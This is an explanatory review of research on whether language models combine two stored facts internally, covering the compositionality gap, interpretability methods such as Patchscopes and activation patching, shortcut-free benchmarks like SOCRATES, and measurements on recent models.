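# Two-hop reasoning inside language models: what failed answers and internal evidence show

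## Two-hop questions and the two kinds of evidence about them

A two-hop question requires chaining two facts, where the answer to the first is the subject of the second. For example, answering "Who was the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" requires knowing that John Lennon performed Imagine and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers use such questions to test large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model can often name the performer of Imagine and John Lennon's spouse when asked separately, yet give a wrong name when it must answer the combined question immediately.

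Researchers have two kinds of evidence about this failure. Behavioural evidence shows which questions the model answers correctly, and under what conditions. Internal evidence comes from the numbers that the network computes on the way to an answer. Oddly, researchers can often recover the intermediate answer, John Lennon, from those numbers even when the final answer is wrong.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used the Imagine question as their running example in a study of six openly available models, and built 82,020 questions like it from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, write each relation as a function, which makes the chaining easy to see. With e for an entity and r for a relation, the two facts are:

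- r1(e1) = e2: the performer of Imagine is John Lennon.
- r2(e2) = e3: the spouse of John Lennon is Yoko Ono.

The two-hop question asks for r2(r1(e1)). Imagine is the source entity, Yoko Ono is the target entity, and John Lennon, whom the question never names, is the bridge entity. The first hop goes from the source to the bridge, and the second goes from the bridge to the target. The notation assumes that each relation has exactly one answer, but some have more than one. Lennon, for example, had an earlier wife. Yang and colleagues therefore chose facts with only one answer, or with one answer far better known than the rest.

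### How a transformer processes the question

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, once and in a fixed order. The models Biran and colleagues studied have between 32 and 80 layers. The vector at a given token position after a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the token with the highest score normally comes next.

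Each layer adds the outputs of two components to a hidden state. Attention brings in information from other positions, which in these models are only earlier ones, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Researchers usually pose the question as a sentence to complete, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Two positions in this prompt are important. The last token of the source entity, which Biran and colleagues call t1, is the first place where the model has both "the performer of" and "Imagine" available. The last token of the prompt, t2, is where the model has to produce the answer. Whatever the model works out at t1 can reach t2 only through attention.

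On the usual account, the MLP layers supply the stored facts. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, tested this on GPT-2 by cancelling the updates that each component makes at the last token of a subject's name. They counted how many words related to the subject they could still read from the hidden state there. Cancelling early MLP updates cut the share of such words by about 88 percent, while cancelling attention updates cut it by less than 30 percent. But the same researchers found that attention layers store some facts too. An attention component's own parameters linked subject and answer in 30 percent of the cases where attention retrieved the answer in GPT-2, and in 39 percent in the larger GPT-J. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models,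 early attention layers contribute more to recall at the last subject token than the MLP layers do.

For two-hop questions, the layer that stores a fact matters more than the component that stores it. Suppose a model stores the link from John Lennon to Yoko Ono in layer 10 but doesn't identify John Lennon until layer 15. The computation cannot return to an earlier layer, so unless a later layer holds a second copy of the link, the model fails the question even though it has both facts.

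This is why it helps to write the bridge entity out. Once a model has written "John Lennon", those words become input tokens and pass through every layer. The second hop then starts at the first layer with the name already given, much as if someone had asked only who Lennon's spouse was. Intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer are called a chain of thought. In latent reasoning, the model reaches the answer through internal computation alone. On a task that needs two steps of factual recall, *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) measured 19.6 percent accuracy for ordinary answers and 35.7 percent with a chain of thought, so most answers were wrong even when the model wrote the steps out.

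### Four methods for looking inside

The logit lens takes a hidden state from a middle layer and converts it into word scores, using the conversion that the model normally applies only at the end. If "John" scores high at t1, the hidden state there contains some information that favors that word. Yang and colleagues measure recall of the bridge entity this way, but they use only the first token of the name, so a high score for "John" doesn't show which John the model has recalled. The lens also works badly in early layers, where hidden states are not yet in a form that suits the final conversion, so a low score there is weak evidence that the information is missing.

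Patchscopes, introduced by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, inserts a hidden state into a different prompt and has the model describe in words what the state encodes. Biran and colleagues used a prompt with one-line descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a placeholder. They put the state from t1 in the placeholder's position and checked whether the model went on to describe John Lennon. Patchscopes recovers whole names and works in early layers where the logit lens fails. Its weakness, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out, is that the layers after the insertion keep computing and can add information the original state did not contain.

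Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this weakness in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They compared Patchscopes with a baseline in which the model read the original text and answered the same questions. For a version of Llama 3.1, the baseline averaged 0.64 over six kinds of factual question and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. When the reading model had knowledge that the inspected model lacked, the descriptions often reflected the reading model's knowledge. In the Imagine case, the state at t1 might hold only "Imagine" and "performer", and the reading run, which has the same stored facts, might work out John Lennon by itself. Biran and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that if later layers can extract the name in the reading run, they can probably extract it in the original run too. Their scoring was also generous, since they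 tried every insertion layer, sampled three continuations each time, and counted one mention as a success.

Activation patching replaces a hidden state during a run to see whether the output changes. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" as an example. They save the internal states from the second prompt, copy one into a run on the first, and check whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Copying from a working run into a failing one tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary to maintain the answer. Either result applies only to the kind of difference between the two prompts, and backup components can take over from a disrupted one, making it look less important than it is. *Towards Best Practices of Activation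 Patching in Language Models* (2023) adds that the choice of metric and of corrupted prompt can change the conclusion. A variant called back-patching copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one.

Attention knockout blocks attention from one position to another in chosen layers. If the answer changes when t2 can no longer attend to t1, the answer depends on information passed from t1 to t2 in those layers. The method does not identify that information, since the answer would also suffer if only the song title were passed. Because information may also have passed in earlier layers, Geva and colleagues block several neighbouring layers at once.

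### Decodable, influential, combined

Saying that a model "represents John Lennon" can mean three things. The weakest claim is that some method can decode the bridge entity from a hidden state. A stronger claim is that this hidden state affects the answer, so changing it changes the output. The third claim, and the one that matters for reasoning, is that the model combines the bridge entity with a second fact.

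A variable can be decodable from a model's hidden state and still have little effect on its output. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, where the relevant variables are known exactly. They could decode how deeply nested each position was, yet deleting that information from the hidden state barely changed performance. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by about one. Other interventions suggested that the decodable variables still help to steer attention. Sharma and colleagues also warn that the gap between decodability and causal use may be smaller in tasks that integrate several variables. Two-hop questions are arguably such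 tasks, so the result shows that a gap is possible but may not carry over to them.

Internal states can also affect a model's answer when little relevant information can be decoded from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes this in image models that count objects. Replacing certain middle-layer states flipped the count, although simple classifiers could read little count information from those states. Failing to decode John Lennon from a language model's states therefore would not show that he plays no part in its answer.

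In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe, which is a simple classifier fitted to hidden states, recovered the correct answer from the final layer with 74 percent accuracy on trials where the model had chosen a wrong one. Information that a probe recovers in this way can still be present in the model's output scores, as a counterexample in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) shows. In the example, a hypothetical model always picks the first of two options, while the score it assigns to the second perfectly tracks whether that option is correct. A probe on the hidden state would be right on every error, but so would a probe on the output scores, because the model goes wrong only in its final choice.

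Showing that a hidden state influences the answer does not show that the model combines the bridge entity with the second relation. A hidden state that encodes John Lennon might raise the score of every name that often appears near his, Yoko Ono's most of all, whatever relation the question specifies. Patching that state would then change the answer even though the model made no second hop. Evidence of combination has to show that the answer follows the second relation. Replacing Lennon's state with Stevie Wonder's should make the model name Wonder's spouse, and changing "spouse" to "mother" in the question should make it name Lennon's mother. Yang and colleagues' experiment comes closer to this test than plain patching does. They push the hidden state towards stronger recall of the bridge entity and check whether the model's output for the two-hop question becomes more like its output for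 the direct question about that entity.

### Three readings of the evidence

There are three possible explanations for why models answer wrongly even when they have both facts and, often, the bridge entity in a decodable form.

1. **The shortcut reading.** Models do not combine facts latently. When they answer correctly, they rely on shortcuts, such as a learned association between Imagine and Yoko Ono.
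2. **The general reading.** Models combine facts latently as a matter of course, and the failures are incidental: an awkward phrasing, say, or a shaky grasp of one of the facts.
3. **The conditional reading.** Models combine facts under some conditions and fail under others for identifiable internal reasons, such as reaching the bridge entity after the layers that hold the second fact.

A wrong answer is consistent with all three explanations. If a model completes the Imagine prompt with "Linda McCartney", it may have lacked a shortcut, made an error on a kind of question it normally answers correctly, or reached John Lennon too late to use him. Correct answers are hardly more informative on their own, because a model may mix several routes to one answer. Yang and colleagues expect these routes to range from shallow matching of words that occur together to real multi-hop reasoning, possibly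 within a single prediction.

All three readings can also explain why the bridge entity is decodable. With Patchscopes, Biran and colleagues recovered it at t1 in 41 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the model and on whether the final answer was right. In LLaMA 2 13B, the figures were 49 percent for correct answers and 48 percent for wrong ones, so the presence of the bridge entity hardly distinguishes success from failure in that model. On the shortcut reading, it may be a by-product of text prediction. John Lennon is a plausible continuation of "the performer of Imagine", so a network trained to predict text could encode the name there whether or not it then uses it to find a spouse. On the general reading, the same figures show that the first hop works, and on the conditional reading, they show that it sometimes works too late.

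Other tests can distinguish these readings. If the shortcut reading is right, accuracy should collapse on questions that have no shortcut. If the general reading is right, a model that reliably recalls two facts should nearly always chain them, even if they never appeared together in its training data. If the conditional reading is right, failures should cluster, and repairing one specific internal step should turn wrong answers into right ones. All of these tests need a measure of failure that excludes errors caused by a missing fact. The usual measure is the compositionality gap, which is the share of two-hop questions that a model answers wrongly even though it answers both single-fact questions correctly.

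## Measuring the gap between knowing two facts and combining them

Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced the compositionality gap in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* to separate failures to combine facts from failures to know them. Their dataset, Compositional Celebrities, has about 8,600 two-hop questions. Each asks for a fact about a famous person's birthplace or birth year, such as the calling code of the country where Frida Kahlo was born. Many web pages give Kahlo's birthplace as Mexico, and many give Mexico's calling code, but few are likely to mention both. A model has therefore probably learned each fact without reading the answer to the combined question.

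Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models in four sizes, including versions trained further to follow instructions. They asked each model two-hop questions and, separately, the two single-fact questions that each one combined. When a model answered both single-fact questions correctly, it still failed the two-hop question roughly 40 percent of the time, and this share was about the same for small and large models. Larger models answered more two-hop questions correctly, but their single-fact accuracy rose faster with size.

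Accuracy varied widely around that average. Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, correctly answered about 85 percent of the questions about the internet domain of a celebrity's birthplace, but only about 1 percent of those about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the celebrity's birth year. It correctly answered about 80 percent of the single-fact questions across the whole set, so missing facts probably explain only part of the difference. The model may also have scored well in some of the easy categories by using shortcuts, such as guessing a country from the sound of a name.

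### How the gap can stay flat while accuracy rises

The gap is a ratio of two counts:

gap = (questions with both single facts right and the two-hop answer wrong) ÷ (questions with both single facts right)

Questions with a missing fact drop out of both counts. Suppose that two models take the same 1,000 questions, and that neither ever gets a two-hop question right without knowing both facts. With invented counts, the results might look like this:

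| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both single facts right | 300 | 700 |
| Of these, two-hop answer right | 180 | 420 |
| Of these, two-hop answer wrong | 120 | 280 |
| Two-hop accuracy on all 1,000 questions | 18% | 42% |
| Compositionality gap | 120 ÷ 300 = 40% | 280 ÷ 700 = 40% |

The larger model answers more than twice as many two-hop questions correctly, but only because it knows more facts. In general, if a model knows both facts for a share k of the questions and has a gap g, its two-hop accuracy is k × (1 − g), plus whatever it gets right by guessing or using a shortcut. A rise in accuracy alone does not show whether k rose or g fell.

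*Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a different quantity, the drop from single-hop to multi-hop accuracy. If single-hop accuracy means having both facts right, that drop is 12 percentage points for the smaller model in the table (30 to 18) and 28 points for the larger one (70 to 42). The larger model's gap is then more than twice the smaller model's, even though both models fail the same share of the questions whose facts they know.

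A flat ratio can also hide an improvement, because it compares the two models on different questions. The larger model's 700 questions include 400 for which the smaller model lacked a fact, and those facts are probably more obscure. If the larger model answers 210 of the 300 two-hop questions whose facts both models know and 210 of the 400 new ones, its gap is 30 percent on the shared questions and 47.5 percent on the new ones, which is still 40 percent overall.

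Press and colleagues found that Davinci got about 81 percent of the two-hop questions right when it was almost certain of both single answers, but about 43 percent in the group where it was least certain of one of them. A fairer comparison between models would use only questions whose individual facts all the models can recall.

One correct answer to a single-fact question is also weak proof of knowledge, because the model may have guessed or may fail when the wording changes. Yu and colleagues count a question only if the model answers consistently about each fact across several paraphrases. They tested open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on questions about dates and the order of events. Their stricter check removed 15 to 44 percent of the questions that had passed the usual one, and the measured failure rate fell by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points.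 Unstable knowledge had inflated the failure rate in these models, but most of the failures remained. Many of the questions needed four or more facts, so the correction could differ for two-hop questions.

### Chain of thought and self-ask

Press and colleagues also found that the gap narrowed when chain-of-thought examples led the models to write out intermediate steps before answering. They then designed a more structured prompt called self-ask, whose examples contain follow-up questions and their answers, followed by the final answer. On the Imagine question, a model following this pattern would write "Who performed Imagine?", answer "John Lennon", then write and answer a second question about Lennon's spouse before answering the original question. Each follow-up requires only one fact, so the model never has to look up two in one step. Because every follow-up starts with the same label,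 a program can intercept it, send it to a search engine and insert the result as the intermediate answer.

To test the method, Press and colleagues wrote Bamboogle, a set of 125 two-hop questions that Google's search engine answered wrongly. Self-ask beat chain of thought by about 11 percentage points on Bamboogle and by less on two existing sets of multi-hop questions. Adding the search engine raised accuracy further, but this is weak evidence about the gap because a search engine can supply facts the model lacks. Without search, the model's stored facts stay the same and only the way it reaches the answer changes, so the gains suggest that much of the gap comes from having to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Yu and colleagues found a similar effect in newer models, where allowing chain of thought cut the failures that remained after their stricter check by a factor of three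 to five.

### Measurements on later models

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in newer models and found that it does shrink with size. In Meta's Llama 3 family, it fell from 72 percent at 1 billion parameters to 39 percent at 405 billion. In OLMo 2, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, it fell from 74 percent at 1 billion to 49 percent at 32 billion. The improvements got smaller as the models grew, and the 405-billion model trained to follow instructions did no better than the 70-billion one.

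These results qualify the flat trend in GPT-3. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites Press and colleagues for the claim that scale alone does not solve the problem, and the newer figures are consistent with that. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) cites Press and colleagues for the claim that the gap is "robust to model scale". The drop from 72 to 39 percent fits this second claim less well.

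The newer figures come from only four tasks with 100 examples each, and only two of those tasks resemble the Imagine question. One asks for the capital of the country where a park lies, and the other asks for the birth year of a book's author. The remaining two ask for the Spanish translation of a word's antonym and the result of adding 100 to a number and then doubling the sum. The gap for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 ranged from 20 to 100 percent across a larger set of 18 tasks. For this model, Khandelwal and Pavlick found no correlation across tasks between the share of examples with every step right and the share with the combined answer right as well.

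They also tested reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering, and gave them a budget of 2,000 reasoning tokens. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18 percent, compared with 49 percent for GPT-4o, an ordinary model of the same generation. DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 31 percent, compared with 41 percent for DeepSeek-V3. The lower figures do not measure latent reasoning, since these models can write down the bridge entity first. The two OpenAI models may also differ in ways the company has not disclosed, so written reasoning may not account for the whole 31-point difference between them.

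Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, made a cleaner comparison by keeping the model fixed and changing the instruction. They tested 19 models, and a revised version of their paper covers releases up to the first half of 2025, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They took two-hop questions from the set that Biran and colleagues built and asked each one twice, once with an instruction to work step by step and once with an instruction to reply with a single noun phrase and no reasoning. For each model, they kept only questions for which it answered both single-fact questions correctly. They also dropped questions the model could answer with the source entity or the first relation missing, since a correct answer without that information suggests a guess.

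The models did better with chain of thought, though the difference may be shrinking as models grow. Many models scored zero in most question categories without it, while most models outside the Qwen 2.5 family answered some questions correctly in at least half the categories with it. Balesni and colleagues removed questions where a model didn't know one of the two facts, so the failure rate without chain of thought is the compositionality gap on the remaining questions. They warn that some of the correct answers may have been memorised from training data.

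### Choices that move the number

Prompt format is one reason these figures are hard to compare. Press and colleagues wrote their questions out in full. Khandelwal and Pavlick gave ten pairs of inputs and outputs followed by a new input, so that "Heartbreak Hotel" should lead to "1935". They did not state the task, which was to give the birth year of the song's artist, so a model could fail because it had not worked out the task, even if it knew that Elvis Presley recorded the song and was born in 1935. When they added a short instruction naming the task, the gap fell more steeply with model size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it. Changing only the layout of the examples made no significant difference in the 3-billion-parameter model.

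Even small changes of wording can change the measured gap. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 chains of facts. One of them, Qwen3-1.7B, answered all 40 single-fact questions correctly, but only 12 of the 20 two-hop questions in one phrasing and 14 in another. Its gap was therefore 40 percent or 30 percent, a difference of only two questions. A typical error in these models was to stop at the bridge entity, for instance answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

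The scoring rule also affects the measured gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick used exact-match scoring, which accepts an answer only if it matches the reference text. The reference answer for the capital of Mount Rainier National Park's country is "Washington, D.C.", so exact match would reject "Washington". Rejecting that answer to the two-hop question would count a success as a failure and raise the gap. Rejecting it for the single-fact question about the capital of the United States would remove the two-hop question from the count, which could move the gap either way.

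One way to avoid marking correct answers wrong is to accept a list of aliases, such as "USA" for "United States". A short list still rejects some correct answers, but a longer one can accept wrong ones. For example, "Washington" as an alias for "Washington, D.C." could also refer to the state. The single-fact and two-hop questions should use the same list, or a difference in scoring will look like a difference in reasoning.

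Balesni and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether a reply contained the content of the reference answer. This method can accept variant names, but the judge had to treat the reference as true even if it seemed wrong. An outdated reference does less harm here than in an ordinary test, because a model that gives the newer answer to the single-fact question fails that question, and the two-hop question is then excluded. Questions with two defensible answers are a bigger problem. If a model names Yoko Ono as Lennon's spouse when asked directly but his first wife in the two-hop version, the scorer records a failure to combine the two facts.

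Formatting may also affect measured accuracy. In *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026), a study of models that take audio input, a chain-of-thought prompt appeared to raise one model's accuracy on maths questions by 41.67 percentage points. The scorer accepted only answers inside required tags, and the prompt mostly made the model use those tags more often. When another language model extracted the answers instead, the prompt hardly changed accuracy.

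Some models write a chain of thought that the user never sees, so an answer that looks immediate may follow several written steps. Balesni and colleagues could not always suppress this hidden reasoning in models such as OpenAI's o-series, so they left reasoning models out. This keeps hidden reasoning from affecting the results, but it also excludes a growing share of the strongest systems.

### Evidence from 2026

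In January 2026, Greenblatt reported much better results than earlier work had led researchers to expect (*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*). The questions chain facts that seldom appear together, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Always giving the most common answer would score below 5 percent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of the two-hop questions correctly and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31 percent, while the much older GPT-4 managed 9.7 percent.

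The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 depend on filler tokens. Greenblatt followed each question with the numbers from 1 to 300, which add no information but give the model more token positions to compute over before it answers. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro fell to 46 percent and Opus 4 to 17 percent. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also found that filler raised accuracy in many frontier models. The model can't write out the bridge entity in either condition, but gaps measured with and without filler are not comparable.

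Gemini 3 Pro also has no setting that turns its reasoning off. Greenblatt got around this by writing the start of the model's reply and marking any response wrong if it came back with reasoning. This could understate the model's ability, because the set-up is unusual and some of the rejected answers may have been right. The method could also overstate that ability if the model sometimes reasoned and the service did not return the text. Greenblatt put the chance of a significant overestimate at a bit under 10 percent, partly because the same method gave low scores on four-hop questions, which hidden reasoning should have made easier.

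The choice of facts also made a large difference. On questions about better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31 to 52 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60 to 53 percent. One model's lead over another may thus depend heavily on which facts the questions use.

These figures are accuracies, and calculating the gaps requires knowing how accurate each model was on the single facts. Greenblatt reports that Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7 percent of them right. Since Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 on the chained questions, its gap on this set must have been roughly 69 percent or more. If Gemini 3 Pro was equally accurate on the single facts, its gap was about 40 percent with filler and 54 percent without. Neither figure is directly comparable to the 40 percent for GPT-3, because Greenblatt chose the questions to make guessing and memorisation difficult.

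More recent evidence is informal. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, 2026) compared that model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 handwritten prompts, with at least 20 attempts at each. The models were instructed to answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens every time. Astra was never worse than Sol and was often far better. One prompt required recalling the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, counting the letters in his surname and naming the element with that atomic number. Astra got it right every time and Sol 30 percent of the time. When the prompt identified Belgrade only as the farthest-downstream capital on the longest river through Einstein's birth city, Astra fell to 20 percent and Sol to zero.

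Subramani suspects that Astra benefits from a looped design, which passes hidden states through the same layers more than once, giving the model extra chances to retrieve a fact. The comparison does not test that explanation. It also cannot be used to calculate a compositionality gap, because Subramani did not ask about the single facts separately and many of the prompts chain more than two facts. The current size of the gap in leading models is therefore not established. Measuring it would require testing each model on the single facts, using questions that are hard to guess, and reliably controlling hidden reasoning.

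## Correct answers that do not require combining facts

The compositionality gap counts every correct two-hop answer as a success at combining facts, but a model can reach a correct answer in other ways. For the question "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?", the bridge entity is 1984 and the target entity is the United States, because Los Angeles held the Games that year. A model could answer correctly without working out the year.

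A model can answer correctly without combining facts if it associates the source directly with the target. Johansson is an American actor, so many documents mention her and the United States together, and her name alone makes that country a likely answer. A model can also guess from the wording of the relation. The United States has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than any other country, so it is the best guess when a question asks which country hosted them in someone's birth year, regardless of who the person is. Researchers call both methods shortcuts.

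Models take similar shortcuts with single facts. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) studied 32 models from the BERT family, an earlier generation of networks that fill in missing words. They estimated that BERT-base was about 18.5 percentage points more likely to choose an answer when it was the one that appeared most often with the subject in the training text. The effect was about 12.4 points for the answer that appeared most often with the phrase expressing the relation, and only about 3 points when the exact sentence appeared in the training text. Retraining the models on altered text would have been impractical, so the researchers based these estimates on existing text and models. They had to assume that no unmeasured factor influenced both the text statistics and the answers.

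In a two-hop test, either shortcut makes the gap look smaller than it is, because the model gets some answers right without combining facts. Press and colleagues chose their celebrity questions to avoid this. But in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) checked those questions against one public corpus and found that the source and target appeared together for 85.3 percent of them.

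Other question sets have the same problem. In *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted how often the source and target of each of 3,000 two- to four-hop questions occurred together in Wikipedia. More than two thirds of the pairs occurred together at least once. For a question about where the manufacturer of Fanta has its headquarters, "Fanta" and "Atlanta" occurred together 25,834 times.

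### A test designed to exclude shortcuts

Yang's team, which had measured recall of the bridge entity in its 2024 paper, then built a dataset called SOCRATES, named for "shortcut-free latent reasoning". Each of its 7,232 cases has a two-hop question and the two single-fact questions behind it. The team chose relations and facts that would make guessing difficult, and removed cases that a model might solve by a partial match, such as when the source's name contains part of the answer.

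As their main safeguard, Yang and colleagues searched 4.8 billion documents and dropped any question whose source and target appeared together in any of them. A model trained on similar text should then have had little opportunity to learn a direct link between the two. This filter would remove the Johansson question, which they use to explain the problem, since many pages mention both her and the United States.

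The search does not catch guesses based on the relation, because they need no link between source and target. To find them, the team gave each model ablated prompts, which are versions of a question with some content removed. Without Johansson's name, for instance, nothing in the Olympics question identifies a year. A model that still answers "the United States" could have guessed the answer to the full question, so the case doesn't count for that model, though it can still count for another model that fails the ablated prompt.

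The resulting measure is latent composability:

latent composability = (two-hop questions answered correctly without writing the bridge entity) ÷ (questions with both single facts right, after removing guessable and unusable cases)

On any one set of questions, latent composability is 100 percent minus the compositionality gap, but latent composability is measured only on questions the model can't easily guess. Suppose a model knows both facts for 1,000 questions, of which 200 are guessable. It gets 180 of the guessable ones right and 80 of the other 800. Its compositionality gap is 74 percent, because it fails 740 of the 1,000 questions. Its latent composability is 80 out of 800, or 10 percent, so it fails 90 percent of the questions that fairly test whether it can combine facts.

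### High scores for countries, low scores for years

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models. GPT-4o, one of the strongest, reached a latent composability of only 7.6 percent, compared with 92.8 percent when it could write out a chain of thought. The model evidently had the facts and could connect them in writing, but it rarely connected them when it had to answer at once.

The 7.6 percent equals a gap of about 92 percent, whereas Khandelwal and Pavlick measured 49 percent for the same model. Shortcuts may explain part of the difference, but the two teams also used different relations and prompts, so the figures cannot show how large that part is.

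The overall score conceals a sharp split. With a country as the bridge entity, GPT-4o's latent composability was 84.5 percent. With a year, it was 5.7 percent. The overall score is so close to the lower figure because 6,975 of the 7,232 cases have a year as the bridge entity. If the cases that counted for GPT-4o had the same mix as the whole dataset, the average works out like this:

| Bridge entity | Cases | Share of cases | GPT-4o's rate | Contribution to the overall rate |
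|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 6,975 | 96.4% | 5.7% | 5.5 points |
| Anything else | 257 | 3.6% | about 59% (implied) | 2.1 points |
| All | 7,232 | 100% | 7.6% | 7.6 points |

The implied 59 percent is lower than the 84.5 percent for countries, so the other 257 cases must include some harder types. If half the cases had a country as the bridge entity and half had a year, the same two rates would average 45 percent rather than 7.6 percent. The 7.6 percent therefore mainly reflects the year cases and is weak evidence of how often GPT-4o can combine facts in general.

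The country result comes from at most 257 cases, and probably many fewer. Even if only 100 of them counted, sampling error would be about 7 percentage points either way, far too small to explain the difference. The limited variety of questions is a bigger concern, because a few easy relations could produce a high average. The split also appears beyond GPT-4o, as the best models in the study scored about 80 percent on country questions and about 5 percent on year questions.

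The year questions also do not seem to involve facts that are hard to use. Given the mix of questions in the table, GPT-4o must have answered at least 92.5 percent of the year questions correctly to reach 92.8 percent overall with chain of thought. It therefore seems to struggle with years almost only when it cannot write the year down.

These results count against both the shortcut reading and the general reading of two-hop failure. With shortcuts filtered out, GPT-4o still answered most of the country questions correctly but failed nearly all the year questions, even though it knew both facts for every question counted. The conditional reading fits better, but these results alone do not explain why a country is easier to use than a year.

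Yang and colleagues measured rates about three times as high when they tested models in a way that left shortcuts open. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, concludes that much of the models' apparent reasoning ability is illusory. If the questions in Yang and colleagues' two tests were otherwise equally hard, about two of every three correct answers in the shortcut-prone test would depend on shortcuts. But questions whose source and target often appear together also tend to involve famous people and places. Models may find these questions easier because they know the facts better, so shortcuts may not account for the whole threefold difference.

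### Signs that models combined the facts

Two further analyses looked for evidence that models succeeded on SOCRATES by combining facts. In the first, Yang and colleagues used Patchscopes on Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They recovered the bridge entity more often on country questions than on year questions. One would expect this if the model answers country questions by first identifying the country.

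Pan and colleagues describe this result as a way to tell real reasoning from shortcuts, and write that shortcut-prone questions bypass the bridge entity entirely. The comparison does not support claims this strong, because it was between two types of bridge entity that had both passed the same filter against shortcuts. A low recovery rate for years could mean that the model often fails to work out the year in time, or that Patchscopes is worse at getting a model to describe a year than a country. A difference between types also does not show that, within a type, the model succeeds on the particular questions where the bridge entity is decodable.

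In the second analysis, Yang's team tracked when OLMo 7B first answered each single-fact question and each two-hop question correctly. They could do this because the Allen Institute for AI had released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The model learned to answer the two-hop question in 13 of 110 eligible cases, and in 12 of those 13 it did so only after it had learned both single facts.

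A model must learn two facts before it can combine them, but it can learn a direct link between source and target without knowing either fact. If the three answers had become correct in random order, the two-hop answer would have come last in only about four of the 13 cases. The observed order therefore supports the idea that OLMo combined the facts. However, the two-hop question is also the hardest of the three, and a model may learn harder things later whatever method it uses, so the evidence is not conclusive. The sample is also small, and OLMo never succeeded on the other 97 eligible cases.

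### What the filter removes and what it leaves in

The search for documents that mention both source and target deliberately errs toward excluding questions, so it probably removes some that models answer by combining facts. Two names can appear together in text that teaches a model nothing about the question. In the counts by Ju and colleagues, "Twitter" and "United States of America" occurred together 35,435 times in Wikipedia, but few of those passages can have been about the subject of the question, the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive. Similarly, the 85.3 percent for Press and colleagues' questions means that a shortcut might have been available for most of them, but it doesn't establish that GPT-3 used one.

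The filter also leaves less familiar facts, because famous entities appear together most often. Press and colleagues found that GPT-3's largest model did far better on two-hop questions when it gave both single answers a probability close to 1. A model may give lower probabilities to the remaining facts, even if it recalls them correctly when asked directly, and this could explain part of the low score on SOCRATES.

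The check for guesses can also discard real successes. A model that answers "the United States" when the question does not identify a year may still work out 1984 when the question does identify one, but the check removes the case anyway. This is reasonable if the aim is to avoid false successes, but it means that latent composability describes only the questions where a correct answer would be evidence that the model combined facts.

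Errors in the other direction are possible too. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training data, so 4.8 billion public documents can only approximate it. A document may also refer to an entity by a nickname that the search doesn't recognise. And ablated prompts may fail to reveal a guess that depends on several weak cues. Suppose the source's name and the wording of the relation each make the right answer slightly more likely. The model fails the ablated prompts because neither cue is enough alone, but both together might be enough for it to answer the full question correctly.

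Country questions raise a further difficulty because texts often mention a person, company or university, then its country, then that country's capital or currency. A model can therefore get a lot of practice at these chains, even if no document links the particular source and target in the test. Texts are less likely to go from a person's birth year to the host of that year's Olympics. Answering a new country question correctly would still require combining two facts, since the filter has removed the direct link. But the model might have learned to do this from familiar pairs of relations and be unable to do it with unfamiliar ones.

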